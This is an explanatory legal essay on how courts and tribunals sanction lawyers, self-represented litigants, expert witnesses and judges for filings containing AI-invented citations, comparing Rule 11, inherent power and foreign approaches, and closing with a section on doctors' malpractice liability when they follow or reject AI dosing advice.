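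A judge who wants to make a party pay more than the harm it caused, as punishment, must provide protections normally reserved for criminal cases. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), after a Virginia judge ordered striking miners not to block roads or damage property and announced fines for each future breach. The fines exceeded $64 million, and the union still owed $52 million of that to the state and two counties after it settled with the mining companies. The fines compensated nobody, and the union could not avoid them by obeying later. The Court held that they were criminal penalties and that the union had been entitled to a jury trial. Bergeron, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Brief of Petitioner*, relied on the same distinction to argue for Goodyear that a court that doesn't provide criminal-type protections must limit its award to the harm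 the misconduct directly caused.

Manasco's main purpose was deterrence, which would have made a large fine under inherent power hard to justify. But she imposed no fine, and *Goodyear* and *Bagwell* were about monetary sanctions. Removal from a case and a reprimand that goes to every current client can cost a lawyer far more than $1,600, yet neither decision entitles a lawyer facing those sanctions to a jury or to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

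The closest Supreme Court guidance on discipline of this kind is *In re Snyder* (1985). Robert Snyder, a North Dakota lawyer, wrote an angry letter about the paperwork required to get paid for representing a poor defendant, and refused to apologise. The Eighth Circuit suspended him from practising in its federal courts for six months. The Supreme Court confirmed that courts have inherent authority to suspend or disbar lawyers, but it reversed the suspension because one rude letter was not serious enough to justify it or to show that Snyder was unfit to practise. Under that approach, a judge might discipline a lawyer for gross incompetence without finding bad faith.

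### More fault than the rule it replaces

An honest lawyer who files a false citation without a reasonable inquiry breaks Rule 11. If the same lawyer puts the citation in a discovery motion, which Rule 11 does not cover, the court usually must find bad faith to impose sanctions under its inherent power, a higher level of fault than Rule 11 requires. Parness compares the fault that different sanctioning powers require and finds no consistent reason for the variation.

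| Source of authority | What it covers | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 11 | Signed filings outside discovery | An unreasonable inquiry |
| Rule 16(f) | Missed pretrial conferences and breaches of scheduling orders | Usually none beyond the breach |
| Rule 37 | Failures in discovery | Usually none; intent for the harshest penalties over lost electronic data |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1927 | Lawyers who multiply proceedings | Unreasonable and vexatious conduct |
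| Inherent power | Any abuse of the litigation process | Usually bad faith |

Courts have good reason to require greater fault when no rule applies. A written rule tells people in advance what they must do, so it is fair to punish them for carelessly failing to do it. Without a rule, whether punishment is fair depends partly on the offender's state of mind. A lawyer who lies to a judge knows without a rule that it is wrong, but one who misunderstands what checking the court expects may have had no fair warning. This reason is weaker for fake citations, because every lawyer knows that a cited case must exist.

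In the Eleventh Circuit, the test for bad faith comes from *Purchasing Power v. Bluestem Brands* (2017). The lawyers in that case had wrongly told the court that it had jurisdiction, and the mistake emerged only after years of litigation. The trial judge sanctioned them for recklessness, and the Eleventh Circuit reversed. It held that bad faith means a dishonest or abusive state of mind. If there is no direct evidence of that state of mind, a judge can infer it from conduct "so egregious that it could only be committed in bad faith". Simple recklessness is a starting point for showing bad faith but is not enough by itself.

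Three invented lawyers show how this works. Each files a discovery motion in Alabama that cites a non-existent case.

Ana uses a research tool from a well-known legal publisher. She checks eleven of her twelve citations, runs short of time and assumes that the last is sound. Under Rule 11, a judge could find her inquiry unreasonable, although she could usually avoid a sanction by withdrawing the paper within the 21 days allowed. In a discovery motion, she could not be sanctioned under the *Purchasing Power* test, because she was only careless and nobody could infer dishonesty from one unchecked citation.

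Ben has read his firm's warning that chatbots invent cases, but he pastes six citations from a chatbot into a motion without opening any of them. This is reckless because he knows the risk, but a court must find something more than recklessness to sanction him under its inherent power. Under Manasco's approach, the firm's warning and the ease of checking would probably be enough, even though Ben filed only one motion.

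Read literally, the *Purchasing Power* test weighs against finding bad faith here. Ben's conduct would meet it only if bad faith were the sole possible explanation, and an obvious alternative is that he was lazy and trusted the software. Manasco found Matthew Reeves, who had used ChatGPT, to be sincerely remorseful, and nothing in her order suggests that he knew the cases were fake. The *Purchasing Power* test uses extreme conduct as evidence of bad faith, but she treated his extreme carelessness as equivalent to bad faith, which extends "tantamount to bad faith" to careless use of AI.

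Manasco had some authority for this reading. The phrase "tantamount to bad faith" suggests that conduct short of actual bad faith can sometimes be enough. Under *Barnes v. Dalton* (1998), an earlier Eleventh Circuit decision, a lawyer shows bad faith by "knowingly or recklessly" raising a frivolous argument, and a particularly egregious failure to investigate can also suffice. These statements are hard to reconcile with the rule that simple recklessness is not enough, so a judge dealing with Ben could find support for either result.

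Carla's opponent tells her that one of the cases she cited doesn't exist. She asks a chatbot to write the missing decision and files the result as an exhibit. That is direct evidence of bad faith, so the court can use its inherent power against her without extending it. But she has also broken the candour rule by knowingly making a false statement to the court. Inherent power is easiest to use against a lawyer whom a written rule already covers, and it doesn't reach Ana, who depends most on the gap in the rules.

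Some courts have said less about state of mind. In *Parnell*, the Eleventh Circuit recited the *Purchasing Power* test but left out its warning that simple recklessness is not enough. It then ordered the lawyer's side to pay fees without expressly finding bad faith. The court criticised the lawyer's lack of candour and suggested that he had breached Model Rule 1.1 on competence, which Manasco did not discuss. The court's own Rule 27-4 was another possible basis for the fees, so *Parnell* does not establish that carelessness is enough for sanctions under the inherent power.

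A magistrate judge, who assists the main trial judge, went further against a self-represented litigant in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's *Maturin v. T-Mobile USA, Inc.* (2025). Carlos Maturin, who was suing his former employer, cited three non-existent cases across several filings, two of them after T-Mobile had pointed out the first. The magistrate judge recommended using the court's inherent power to make him pay the legal fees the false citations had caused. The magistrate judge declined to recommend sanctions for Maturin's misreadings of real cases because he couldn't tell whether they were intentional. Yet his recommendation makes no finding of intent or bad faith about the fake cases, although Maturin's failure to stop after a warning could support a finding of bad faith.

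### *McNair v. Johnson* and the disagreement between circuits

On 14 July 2025, nine days before Manasco's order, the Eleventh Circuit held that some sanctions under inherent power do not require bad faith. James McNair, a Florida prisoner representing himself, had sued a nurse who stopped his medicine for a lung disease. The court's complaint form required him to list every previous case he had brought. It had six spaces and told him to attach extra pages if necessary. McNair listed six cases and left out two. The trial judge dismissed his lawsuit as "malicious" under a statute on prisoner litigation, while acknowledging that the missing cases seemed irrelevant to his claim.

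The Eleventh Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground, the trial court's inherent power to manage its cases and enforce its local rules. The dismissal was without prejudice, meaning McNair could file the case again. A sanction that mild, Newsom wrote for the court, "can follow from unintentional or merely negligent conduct." A dismissal that ends a case permanently would still require a pattern of delay or wilful defiance, and a finding that no lesser sanction would work.

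McNair had broken a written rule, and the form had warned him that an incomplete list could lead to dismissal. The court relied on inherent power to penalize the breach of an existing duty, whereas in *Johnson* the court had to rely on it for the duty as well. *McNair* therefore gives little support for punishing a careless lawyer where no rule applies. But it might allow a judge to strike out Ana's motion, since she could file a corrected one.

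McNair asked the Supreme Court to take the case in January 2026. The petition, No. 25-808, asked whether federal courts may impose sanctions under inherent power without first finding bad faith and, if so, whether negligence is enough, according to SCOTUSblog's *McNair v. Johnson*. Poggio (2026), in *Justices Won't Review Dismissal Of Inmate's 'Malicious' Suit*, reports how McNair's lawyers counted the federal appeals courts:

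| Position, according to the petition | Circuits |
|---|---|
| Bad faith required | Second, Fifth, Seventh, D.C. |
| Bad faith not required | First, Eighth, Eleventh |
| Decisions on both sides | Third, Sixth, Ninth |

In *Brief in Opposition*, the nurse's lawyers, Bentley and Fortenberry (2026), conceded a general disagreement among the circuits but denied that it extended to minor sanctions against self-represented prisoners. They also questioned the count of circuits on each side. The Second Circuit said in 2023 that a court "need not always find bad faith", and a Seventh Circuit judge once argued that careless people should pay the costs they create so that they take more care. The Eleventh Circuit is hard to place because *Purchasing Power* requires bad faith and *McNair* does not.

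Bentley and Fortenberry explained this by arguing that *Chambers* and *Roadway* required bad faith because both cases involved legal fees, and making one side pay the other's lawyers departs from the American Rule. They argued that other sanctions involve no such departure, citing *Link v. Wabash Railroad* (1962), in which the Supreme Court upheld the permanent dismissal of a lawsuit after a lawyer failed to attend a conference, without any finding of bad faith. If they are right, Manasco may not have needed to call the Butler Snow lawyers' conduct tantamount to bad faith, since she awarded no fees.

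McNair's lawyers answered that bad faith limits the power itself, whatever the sanction. Masiello, Gould and colleagues (2026), in *Reply Brief for Petitioner*, read *Link* as a case of probably deliberate delay and warned that without a bad-faith requirement, any missed deadline or clerical mistake could lead to dismissal. They predicted that courts would always find a reason to drop the requirement, for example that the conduct fell into an apparent gap in the rules. Courts do face that temptation in AI cases, although Manasco kept the requirement and stretched it. Three law professors, Pushaw, Wasserman and Barton (2026), also supported McNair in *Brief of Professors Robert J. Pushaw, Howard M. Wasserman, and Benjamin H. Barton*. According to Masiello and colleagues, the professors argued that courts historically used inherent powers only when they were indispensable.

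The fee-based explanation fits the Supreme Court's cases better, because it accounts for both *Link* and *Roadway*. But it oddly requires more fault for a fee award than for outright dismissal, even though the Supreme Court in *Roadway* called a fee award less severe. A rule that matched fault to the severity of the penalty, as Newsom's opinion tries to do, would be easier to defend. Even then, much would depend on how a court judges severity. McNair's lawyers pointed out that refiling could cost him hundreds of dollars and cause a long delay, and a plaintiff whose time limit has expired may be unable to refile.

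The Supreme Court denied the petition on 4 May 2026 without giving reasons (U.S. Supreme Court, *Order List*, 2026). A denial does not endorse the lower court's decision, so the circuits remain split. *McNair* remains binding in Alabama, Florida and Georgia. The Eleventh Circuit (2026) has already quoted it in an appeal about Rule 16(f), which suggests that its reasoning will extend beyond prisoners' lawsuits.

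### England and Canada

English judges face a similar problem, but bad faith causes them fewer difficulties. The High Court's *Hamid jurisdiction* is its inherent power to enforce the duties that lawyers owe to it. It is named after a 2012 case about immigration lawyers who made hopeless last-minute applications to stop deportations. Judges using this power call lawyers to a hearing to explain themselves and can then refer them to their professional regulator.

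In June 2025 the High Court used this procedure in *Ayinde v. Haringey*, which it heard together with *Al-Haroun v. Qatar National Bank*. Frederick Ayinde was suing a London council for housing, and his barrister's written argument cited five non-existent cases. An earlier judge had ordered the barrister and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each. She denied using AI, but the High Court did not accept her explanation and concluded that she had either cited fake cases deliberately or used AI and untruthfully denied it. In *Al-Haroun*, a claim for £89.4 million, the claimant had done legal research with AI and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. Eighteen of the forty-five cases they cited did not exist.

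The High Court listed its options, from public criticism and costs orders to contempt of court and referral to the police. Contempt required much more than carelessness. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* did not meet that threshold because the solicitor had not known that the cases were false. The barrister's conduct did meet it, but the court chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her training and supervision. It referred both lawyers to their regulators. It also warned that in future hearings courts would examine whether the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers had taken practical steps to prevent such errors.

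Later the same year, in *MS (Bangladesh)*, the Upper Tribunal followed *Ayinde* in an immigration appeal. A barrister had relied on a non-existent Court of Appeal decision that ChatGPT had supplied, and the tribunal referred him to the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers.

English courts can match their response to the fault. A statute allows them to make lawyers pay costs wasted by "improper, unreasonable or negligent" conduct, so Ana could have to pay what her opponent spent searching for the missing case. Ben would probably face the same order and a referral to the regulator, while Carla would risk contempt. The court can refer a lawyer without finding dishonesty, because the regulator investigates and decides on any punishment. US judges can make referrals too, as the Eleventh Circuit did in *Parnell*, but they then depend on a regulator that may act slowly or not at all.

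The Supreme Court of British Columbia, a Canadian trial court, distinguished the two levels of fault in *Zhang v. Chen* (2024). A father wanted his children to visit him in China, and his lawyer cited two cases that ChatGPT had invented. The mother's lawyers asked for *special costs*, a punitive award that requires reprehensible conduct. The judge refused because the lawyer had withdrawn the cases before the hearing and had not meant to deceive anyone. Instead, he applied a family court rule on costs wasted through neglect or other fault, and ordered the father's lawyer to pay personally for the extra work she had caused. Because this written rule covered careless lawyers, he could treat her mistake as carelessness and still compensate the other side.

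## Other gaps in the rules on court filings

The closest US equivalent to that British Columbia rule is Rule 11, which Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca*, applied to a filing that cited six court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca in a New York federal court over an alleged injury on a flight, and Avianca asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit as too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT for cases in which an airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit, and put the results into the filing. Schwartz had no licence to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca read the filing for style but did not look up any of the cases.

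Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and Castel ordered LoDuca to produce them. Schwartz had searched for one of them, *Varghese*, without success, but he collected excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca attached them to a sworn affidavit. Neither man admitted where the excerpts came from until late May. Castel ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay a joint penalty of $5,000 and to send his ruling to Mata and to each real judge whom ChatGPT had named as the author of a fake decision.

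Rule 11 applied in Mata because it was a civil suit and the fake cases appeared in a signed filing unrelated to discovery. The rule also covers anyone "responsible for the violation", so Castel could sanction Schwartz, who had not signed the filing.

A federal forgery statute did not apply because it punishes faking a judge's signature or a court's seal, and the decisions ChatGPT made up had neither. Castel also declined to use 28 U.S.C. § 1927, which covers needlessly multiplying proceedings, because he did not think the lawyers had used delaying tactics. His reading weakens the argument that Judge Manasco could have used § 1927 in *Johnson v. Dunn*, where fake citations led to a similar round of orders and explanations.

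### The safe harbour and unprompted sanctions

Even where *Rule 11* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies, its procedure can protect a careless lawyer. A party who wants sanctions must write a separate motion describing the misconduct, send it to the other side and wait 21 days before filing it. If the other side withdraws or corrects the challenged paper during this period, called the *safe harbour*, the party may not file the motion. This encourages quick corrections, but an opponent who has spent hours looking for a fake case recovers nothing under the rule if the lawyer withdraws the paper on day 20.

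An opponent who skips this step can lose an otherwise strong claim to sanctions. In *Riffner v. PNC Bank*, a 2017 decision that did not involve AI, the Seventh Circuit agreed that a lawyer had brought a baseless contract claim, because his client never had a contract with the bank. The court still faulted the sanctions award because the bank had not followed Rule 11's procedure.

A judge can also start Rule 11 proceedings without a motion, by ordering a lawyer to explain the filing. The 21-day period does not apply to these orders, and the committee that revised the rule in 1993 expected judges to issue them mainly in situations "akin to a contempt of court". The Second Circuit therefore set a stricter standard in *In re Pennie & Edmonds LLP* (2003), requiring a judge to find bad faith before sanctioning a lawyer who had no chance to withdraw the paper.

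In New York, therefore, an honest but careless lawyer can avoid Rule 11 sanctions in two ways. If her opponent finds the fake case first, she can withdraw it within 21 days. If the judge finds it first, her honesty is a defence.

Castel had started the sanctions proceedings in *Mata* himself, so he had to find that the lawyers acted in bad faith. He based that finding mostly on what they did after Avianca's warning. LoDuca had falsely told the court that he was on vacation, to get more time for Schwartz, and Schwartz had not disclosed his failed search for *Varghese*. Castel wrote that "the record now would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem promptly.

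But Castel also held that LoDuca acted in bad faith when he signed the original filing, because LoDuca had made no inquiry. Castel thought an inadequate inquiry might only be unreasonable. This distinction would narrow the gap considerably, since many lawyers who file AI fabrications have checked nothing. It faces the same objection as Manasco's reasoning, that failing to check is evidence of laziness more than of dishonesty.

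The rule also limits when a judge can impose a fine on their own initiative. The judge must start the sanctions process before the parties settle or the plaintiff voluntarily drops the claims, so a quick settlement can prevent the fine.

### Criminal cases and appeals

Rule 11 covers papers in civil cases in the federal trial courts. The 1993 committee explained that the rule does not cover a point a lawyer first makes in oral argument, when she may have had no time to study it.

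Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure does not apply in criminal cases. The Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure have their own Rule 11, but it covers guilty pleas. They also require lawyers to sign their motions, but do not treat the signature as a promise that anyone has checked the law.

Judges have responded to AI errors in criminal cases according to how candid the lawyer was. *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina, cites two examples. In *United States v. Hayes* (2025), a California judge treated a federal defender's fabrication as deliberate, partly because he admitted it too late, and fined him $1,500. In *United States v. Simmons* (2026), a federal defender in North Carolina herself reported that her sentencing memorandum contained invented cases, and the judge let her file a corrected version.

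In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a criminal appeal in the Sixth Circuit, the government was paying Steven Howe to represent a man convicted of drug offences. Howe filed a brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters. The judges found three invented quotations attributed to real sources. The brief also claimed that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, when the court had upheld that sentence.

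Howe admitted that an employee had uploaded court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours without properly checking the citations. He had a clean record over forty years. The court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal and referred him for possible discipline.

The Sixth Circuit did this without finding bad faith or mentioning inherent power. It used the control that federal law gives courts over the appointment and pay of lawyers for defendants who cannot afford them. Courts do not have this control over lawyers whose clients pay them. The client in *Farris* also suffered some harm, because his appeal had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs. Kegler Brown, a law firm, compared the decision with *Dec v. Mullin*, a Seventh Circuit ruling from the same week, and concluded that courts agree that lawyers must verify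 AI output but disagree on how severely to punish those who fail to do so.

Civil appeals have their own rules. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), the Fifth Circuit considered a reply brief about sanctions. Robert Fletcher had sued a lender and the credit-reporting agency Experian, claiming that someone had stolen his identity and opened a car finance account in his name. The trial judge found that Fletcher's lawyer, Shawn Jaffer, had barely investigated the claim, and ordered Jaffer and his firm to pay about $20,000 to the lender under Rule 11 and about $13,000 to Experian under § 1927.

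The Fifth Circuit overturned both awards in January 2026. It held that Jaffer deserved a better chance to defend his investigation, and that § 1927 did not apply because the false allegations had come to light early, so he had not multiplied the proceedings. The statute applies to lawyers who prolong a case, so it may not cover a lawyer who should not have filed the case at all.

Heather Hersh, a lawyer at Jaffer's firm, had written the reply brief in that appeal. The court listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in it. One of the quotations was attributed to the lender's own brief. Hersh also wrote that the lender had never served a formal Rule 11 motion, although it had served one at least 21 days before filing it, as the safe harbour requires.

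Hersh first said that she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". When the court asked which ones, she named several legal databases. The judges searched the case summaries on three of them and found none of the quotations. A fourth, Google Scholar, has no such summaries, and the other two sources were generative AI products. Hersh then said that she had used AI only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs, but the court did not believe this.

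The court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming. It relied on its inherent power and on Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 46(c), which allows an appeals court to discipline a lawyer for "conduct unbecoming a member of the bar".

In Elrod's view, "the rules we have are well equipped to handle these types of cases." The Fifth Circuit had already abandoned a proposed rule on AI for similar reasons. But a lawyer can learn very little about what she must do from the phrase "conduct unbecoming," so Rule 46(c) works much like a written general power. The court can apply it to a breach of any court rule without finding bad faith, which is its advantage over inherent power.

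### When the rule covers the misconduct but the penalty is too small

In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the Sixth Circuit had a written rule that covered fake citations but offered too few penalties (Bush, 2026). Glenn Whiting had brought several lawsuits over a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee, and its aftermath. In three appeals, his lawyers, Van Irion and Russ Egli, filed briefs with more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact. For example, they cited a Sixth Circuit decision called *Jones v. Hamilton County* at a page where an unrelated Tenth Circuit case appears. A real *Jones* exists, but it contradicts one of the two points they cited it for.

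The court ordered the two lawyers to supply copies of the authorities they had cited and explain how they had checked them. The lawyers replied that the order was void because a court clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog points out that the opinion never expressly settles whether the lawyers used AI, presumably because they refused to answer.

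Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 38 lets an appeals court order compensation when an appeal is frivolous. Under Bush, an appeal can be frivolous because of the way a lawyer argues it, even if a better lawyer could have found real support for it. Inventing cases meets that test, and Rule 38 doesn't require intent. The rule therefore covered the conduct, but its remedy was inadequate because it allows only damages, including the other side's legal fees, and up to double costs.

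The court ordered Irion and Egli to pay double costs and all the other side's reasonable legal fees for the three appeals. It then used its inherent power to order each of them to pay the court a further $15,000. Both men had been in trouble before for a lack of candour, and a federal trial court suspended Irion for five years during these appeals.

The extra $15,000 is harder to justify than the fees. To impose it under its inherent power, the court had to find bad faith, which under Sixth Circuit law includes an improper motive. The court found such a motive because the lawyers had tried to obtain a result that the law did not allow. Almost anyone who relies on a fake case does the same, so on that reading the requirement would have little effect. The lawyers' defiance of the court's order was better evidence of bad faith.

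The court also called the payments "punitive". The Supreme Court's decisions in *Bagwell* and *Goodyear* suggest that a court needs criminal-style protections before it punishes someone in this way, and the opinion does not discuss whether Irion and Egli were entitled to them. The opinion also justifies fines as a way to repay the court for time spent checking citations, but it does not estimate what that time cost.

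### Self-represented litigants and lawyers who rely on others

Rule 11 binds people who represent themselves. Berman's *Well-Reasoned “Hallucination” Analysis* describes a March 2026 Oklahoma decision, *Brownfield v. Cherokee County School District*. The plaintiff, who had no lawyer, filed a motion for sanctions that cited eight cases that were fake or misrepresented. He admitted using AI without checking its output, and before his hearing he completed a two-month course on AI that cost $1,800. The judge ordered him to pay $500.

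The judge in *Brownfield* raised the issue on the court's own initiative but asked only whether the plaintiff's inquiry was objectively reasonable. The requirement in New York of fault beyond carelessness therefore did not protect him. The judge also described the $500 as partly compensation for the school district's legal costs. This fits badly with Rule 11, which allows a judge to award such costs only if the other side files a motion.

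The larger difficulty with self-represented litigants is finding a suitable remedy. The professional rules on competence and candour do not apply to them, and they have no licence to lose, no client to inform and no firm to share the cost of a sanction. A fine may have little effect on someone who cannot pay it, and dismissing the case could punish a person with a good claim for relying on a chatbot they did not understand.

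Lawyers often sign work that someone else has written. In *Gentry v. Thompson* (Barbier, 2026), four lawyers for the city of New Orleans had their names on a motion to dismiss a civil rights lawsuit. The motion cited nine non-existent cases. Jalen Harris, who had joined the office in 2024, took them from ChatGPT. His supervisor, James Roquemore, rewrote other parts of the brief but did not question the cases, although they stood out in a bulleted list.

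Barbier fined Harris $250 and Roquemore $1,000, because Roquemore was a supervisor with about thirty years' experience and bore more responsibility. He admonished the chief deputy and took no action against the head of the office, who had started the job three days before the filing. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, by contrast, the three Butler Snow lawyers all received the same sanction. Like the judge in *Brownfield*, Barbier acted without a motion from the other side and did not require bad faith.

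*Local counsel* are in a similar position. Many federal courts require out-of-town lawyers to work with a locally licensed one, who may see a brief only shortly before the deadline. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules by filing AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway. Sparing him was humane, but if late delivery becomes a reliable excuse, local counsel will have less reason to insist on seeing drafts early.

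### Government lawyers and invented quotations

Rule 11 applies to government lawyers as it does to others. The difficulty in *Fivehouse* was what conduct the rule requires. Derence Fivehouse was challenging a change to the medicines covered by the US military's health programme. Rudy Renfer, a federal government lawyer, filed a brief that attributed invented quotations to real decisions and misstated their holdings, and Fivehouse noticed the errors.

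Renfer first told the court that he had accidentally filed an unfinished draft. At a hearing on 10 March 2026 he read an apology that did not mention AI, and he admitted using it only when the judge, Robert Numbers, questioned him about each error. He testified that he had panicked on 22 December, when he found he had saved another document over his draft. Numbers did not believe him, because the brief was not due until 30 December. According to news reports, the Justice Department fired Renfer the next day.

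Rule 11 requires a lawyer to certify that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports the filing's legal arguments. Renfer's arguments were valid even though his quotations were not, so Judge Numbers decided that the court's inherent power suited the case better than Rule 11. Other judges have read such rules more broadly. Judge Castel reasoned that a fake decision is not existing law, and Judge Manasco would have applied Rule 11 to fake citations even though real cases supported the same points. A quotation is also arguably a factual claim about what a court wrote, and Rule 11 separately requires evidence for factual claims. Whether the gap in *Fivehouse* exists therefore depends on how narrowly a judge reads the rule.

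The finding that Renfer acted knowingly is less secure. Numbers reasoned that because Renfer intentionally used AI and intentionally filed the brief, he intentionally filed false material. But a person can intentionally file a document without knowing that it is false. Numbers added that AI fabrications are foreseeable, but this supports a finding of carelessness rather than knowledge. Renfer's evasive answers are stronger evidence of dishonesty, although he gave them after the filing.

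Numbers publicly reprimanded Renfer but did not fine him, because losing his job had already cost him more than any fine in a comparable case. Numbers had also ordered the prosecutors' office where Renfer worked to explain why it should not face sanctions, but he punished only Renfer.

### Expert witnesses

Rule 11 does not bind an expert witness who gives a court false references, because the expert is neither a lawyer nor a party. In *Kohls v. Ellison* (2025), opponents of a Minnesota law against election deepfakes asked a federal judge to block it. The state's attorney general filed a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology, on the dangers of deepfakes. The declaration cited two academic articles that did not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

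Hancock said he had used GPT-4o to help draft the declaration and had left himself notes to add citations, which the model apparently processed as instructions to supply the citations. He had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, but perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, and nobody showed that he had intended one.

Judge Laura Provinzino excluded his evidence and refused to let the state file a corrected version, because the errors had destroyed his credibility with the court. She also suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI. This would extend the duty to lawyers, who are best placed to ask, although they would still depend on an honest answer.

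Excluding the evidence penalised the state, which had not known about the errors, more than it penalised Hancock. The state still won the motion, because Provinzino had other grounds for refusing to block the law. In a closer case, a party could lose because of an expert's carelessness and have to sue the expert to recover anything.

### Judges' own errors

In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix by its investors. A lawyer for the company wrote to him that the decision contained invented quotations and misreported the outcomes of other cases, and Neals withdrew it the next day. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named people who were not parties to the case and misquoted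 the law. He replaced the order, called the mistakes clerical and declined to explain further.

Both judges gave fuller accounts in October, after Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to them. Neals reported that an intern had used ChatGPT against his office's policy. Wingate reported that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, and that his office had issued the draft before its usual review. Neals put his policy into writing, and Wingate began requiring a second clerk to check each draft.

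Rule 11 applies to those who present papers to a court, so it does not cover judges. The code of conduct for federal judges requires them to be diligent and to supervise their staff. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint, but the law excludes complaints that directly concern the merits of a ruling. Judges are also immune from claims for damages over their rulings. A party can ask the judge to reconsider, or appeal, but neither step compensates the party for the time spent finding the error.

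Publicity and internal policy filled this gap. In interim guidance issued on 31 July 2025, the federal judiciary's administrative office had allowed courts to use AI, told users to verify its output and warned against delegating core judicial decisions to it, but the guidance gives the parties no remedy. Lawyers such as Hersh and Renfer faced consequences for giving courts incomplete accounts of their AI errors, while Wingate initially did not have to give the parties an explanation.

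### A tribunal without a sanctions rule

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an agency of Congress, hears *bid protests*, which are complaints from companies that believe a federal agency wrongly denied them a contract. Its regulations provide for sanctions for breaking an order that protects confidential documents, but contain no equivalent of Rule 11. Many protesters also appear without a lawyer.

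In May 2025, in *Raven Investigations & Security Consulting*, the GAO warned a company about citations to non-existent decisions and said it had an inherent right to dismiss protests and impose sanctions to protect its process. In September 2025, it dismissed a protest by another company, Oready, for this kind of abuse.

Inherent power is harder to justify for the GAO than for a court. The Supreme Court based inherent power on what courts need to function, while an agency normally has only the powers that Congress gives it. A statute allows the GAO to dismiss frivolous protests, which would support at least some dismissals over fake citations. It would not clearly support other penalties, such as barring a company from future protests. Even after a dismissal, a company can usually take its complaint to the Court of Federal Claims, which has its own version of Rule 11.

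For each case, the table shows which of the five elements the most obvious rule lacked and what the court or agency used instead.

| Case | Missing element | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | None, although the judge had to find bad faith | Rule 11 |
| *Farris* | Occasion: a criminal appeal | Control over appointed lawyers; referral for discipline |
| *Fletcher* | Occasion: a civil appeal | Appellate Rule 46(c) and inherent power |
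| *Whiting* | Remedy: only damages, fees and costs | Inherent power |
| *Fivehouse* | Conduct: valid arguments with invented quotations | Inherent power |
| *Kohls* | Persons: an expert witness | Exclusion of the evidence |
| New Jersey and Mississippi rulings | Persons: judges and their staff | Withdrawal, Senate questions and internal guidance |
| *Oready* | Occasion: a bid protest | Authority that the GAO calls inherent |

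## Medical duties under the standard of care, device review and licensing

American medicine has three mechanisms for dealing with AI errors. An injured patient can sue the doctor for malpractice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some medical software before it is sold, and state boards license and discipline doctors. Doctors have no equivalent of Rule 11, under which a lawyer's signature certifies that someone has checked the work.

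### Malpractice and a chemotherapy dose

A patient who sues for malpractice must prove that the doctor owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach harmed her. Doctors owe this duty to everyone they treat, so the dispute is usually about breach and causation. Courts have traditionally judged breach by custom, asking whether the doctor used the skill and knowledge that other doctors normally have. Some states now ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Under either test, each side usually calls medical experts to describe good practice.

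Causation can be just as difficult to prove, because a seriously ill patient might have declined under any treatment. Wei, Verona and colleagues note in *Explainability matters* (2025) that many US states therefore allow compensation for a lost chance of recovery.

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, considered how AI advice fits into this framework. One of their examples is a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital uses an AI system to recommend a dose of chemotherapy. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, later specified a standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks and an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. If the doctor must choose between these two doses and only one is right for this patient, there are eight possible outcomes.

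| | AI recommends | AI is | Doctor gives | Patient | Is the doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 mg | Right | 900 mg | Recovers | No |
| 2 | 900 mg | Right | 4,500 mg | Injured | Probably |
| 3 | 900 mg | Wrong | 900 mg | Injured | Probably not |
| 4 | 900 mg | Wrong | 4,500 mg | Recovers | No |
| 5 | 4,500 mg | Right | 4,500 mg | Recovers | No |
| 6 | 4,500 mg | Right | 900 mg | Injured | Probably not |
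| 7 | 4,500 mg | Wrong | 4,500 mg | Injured | Probably |
| 8 | 4,500 mg | Wrong | 900 mg | Recovers | No |

The AI's advice does not change the last column. The doctor is probably liable if she gives the unusual dose and it injures the patient, and otherwise she is not. Price and colleagues concluded that the safest legal use of medical AI is "as a confirmatory tool", according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. They regretted this, because a doctor who accepts only advice she already agrees with gets little benefit from the software.

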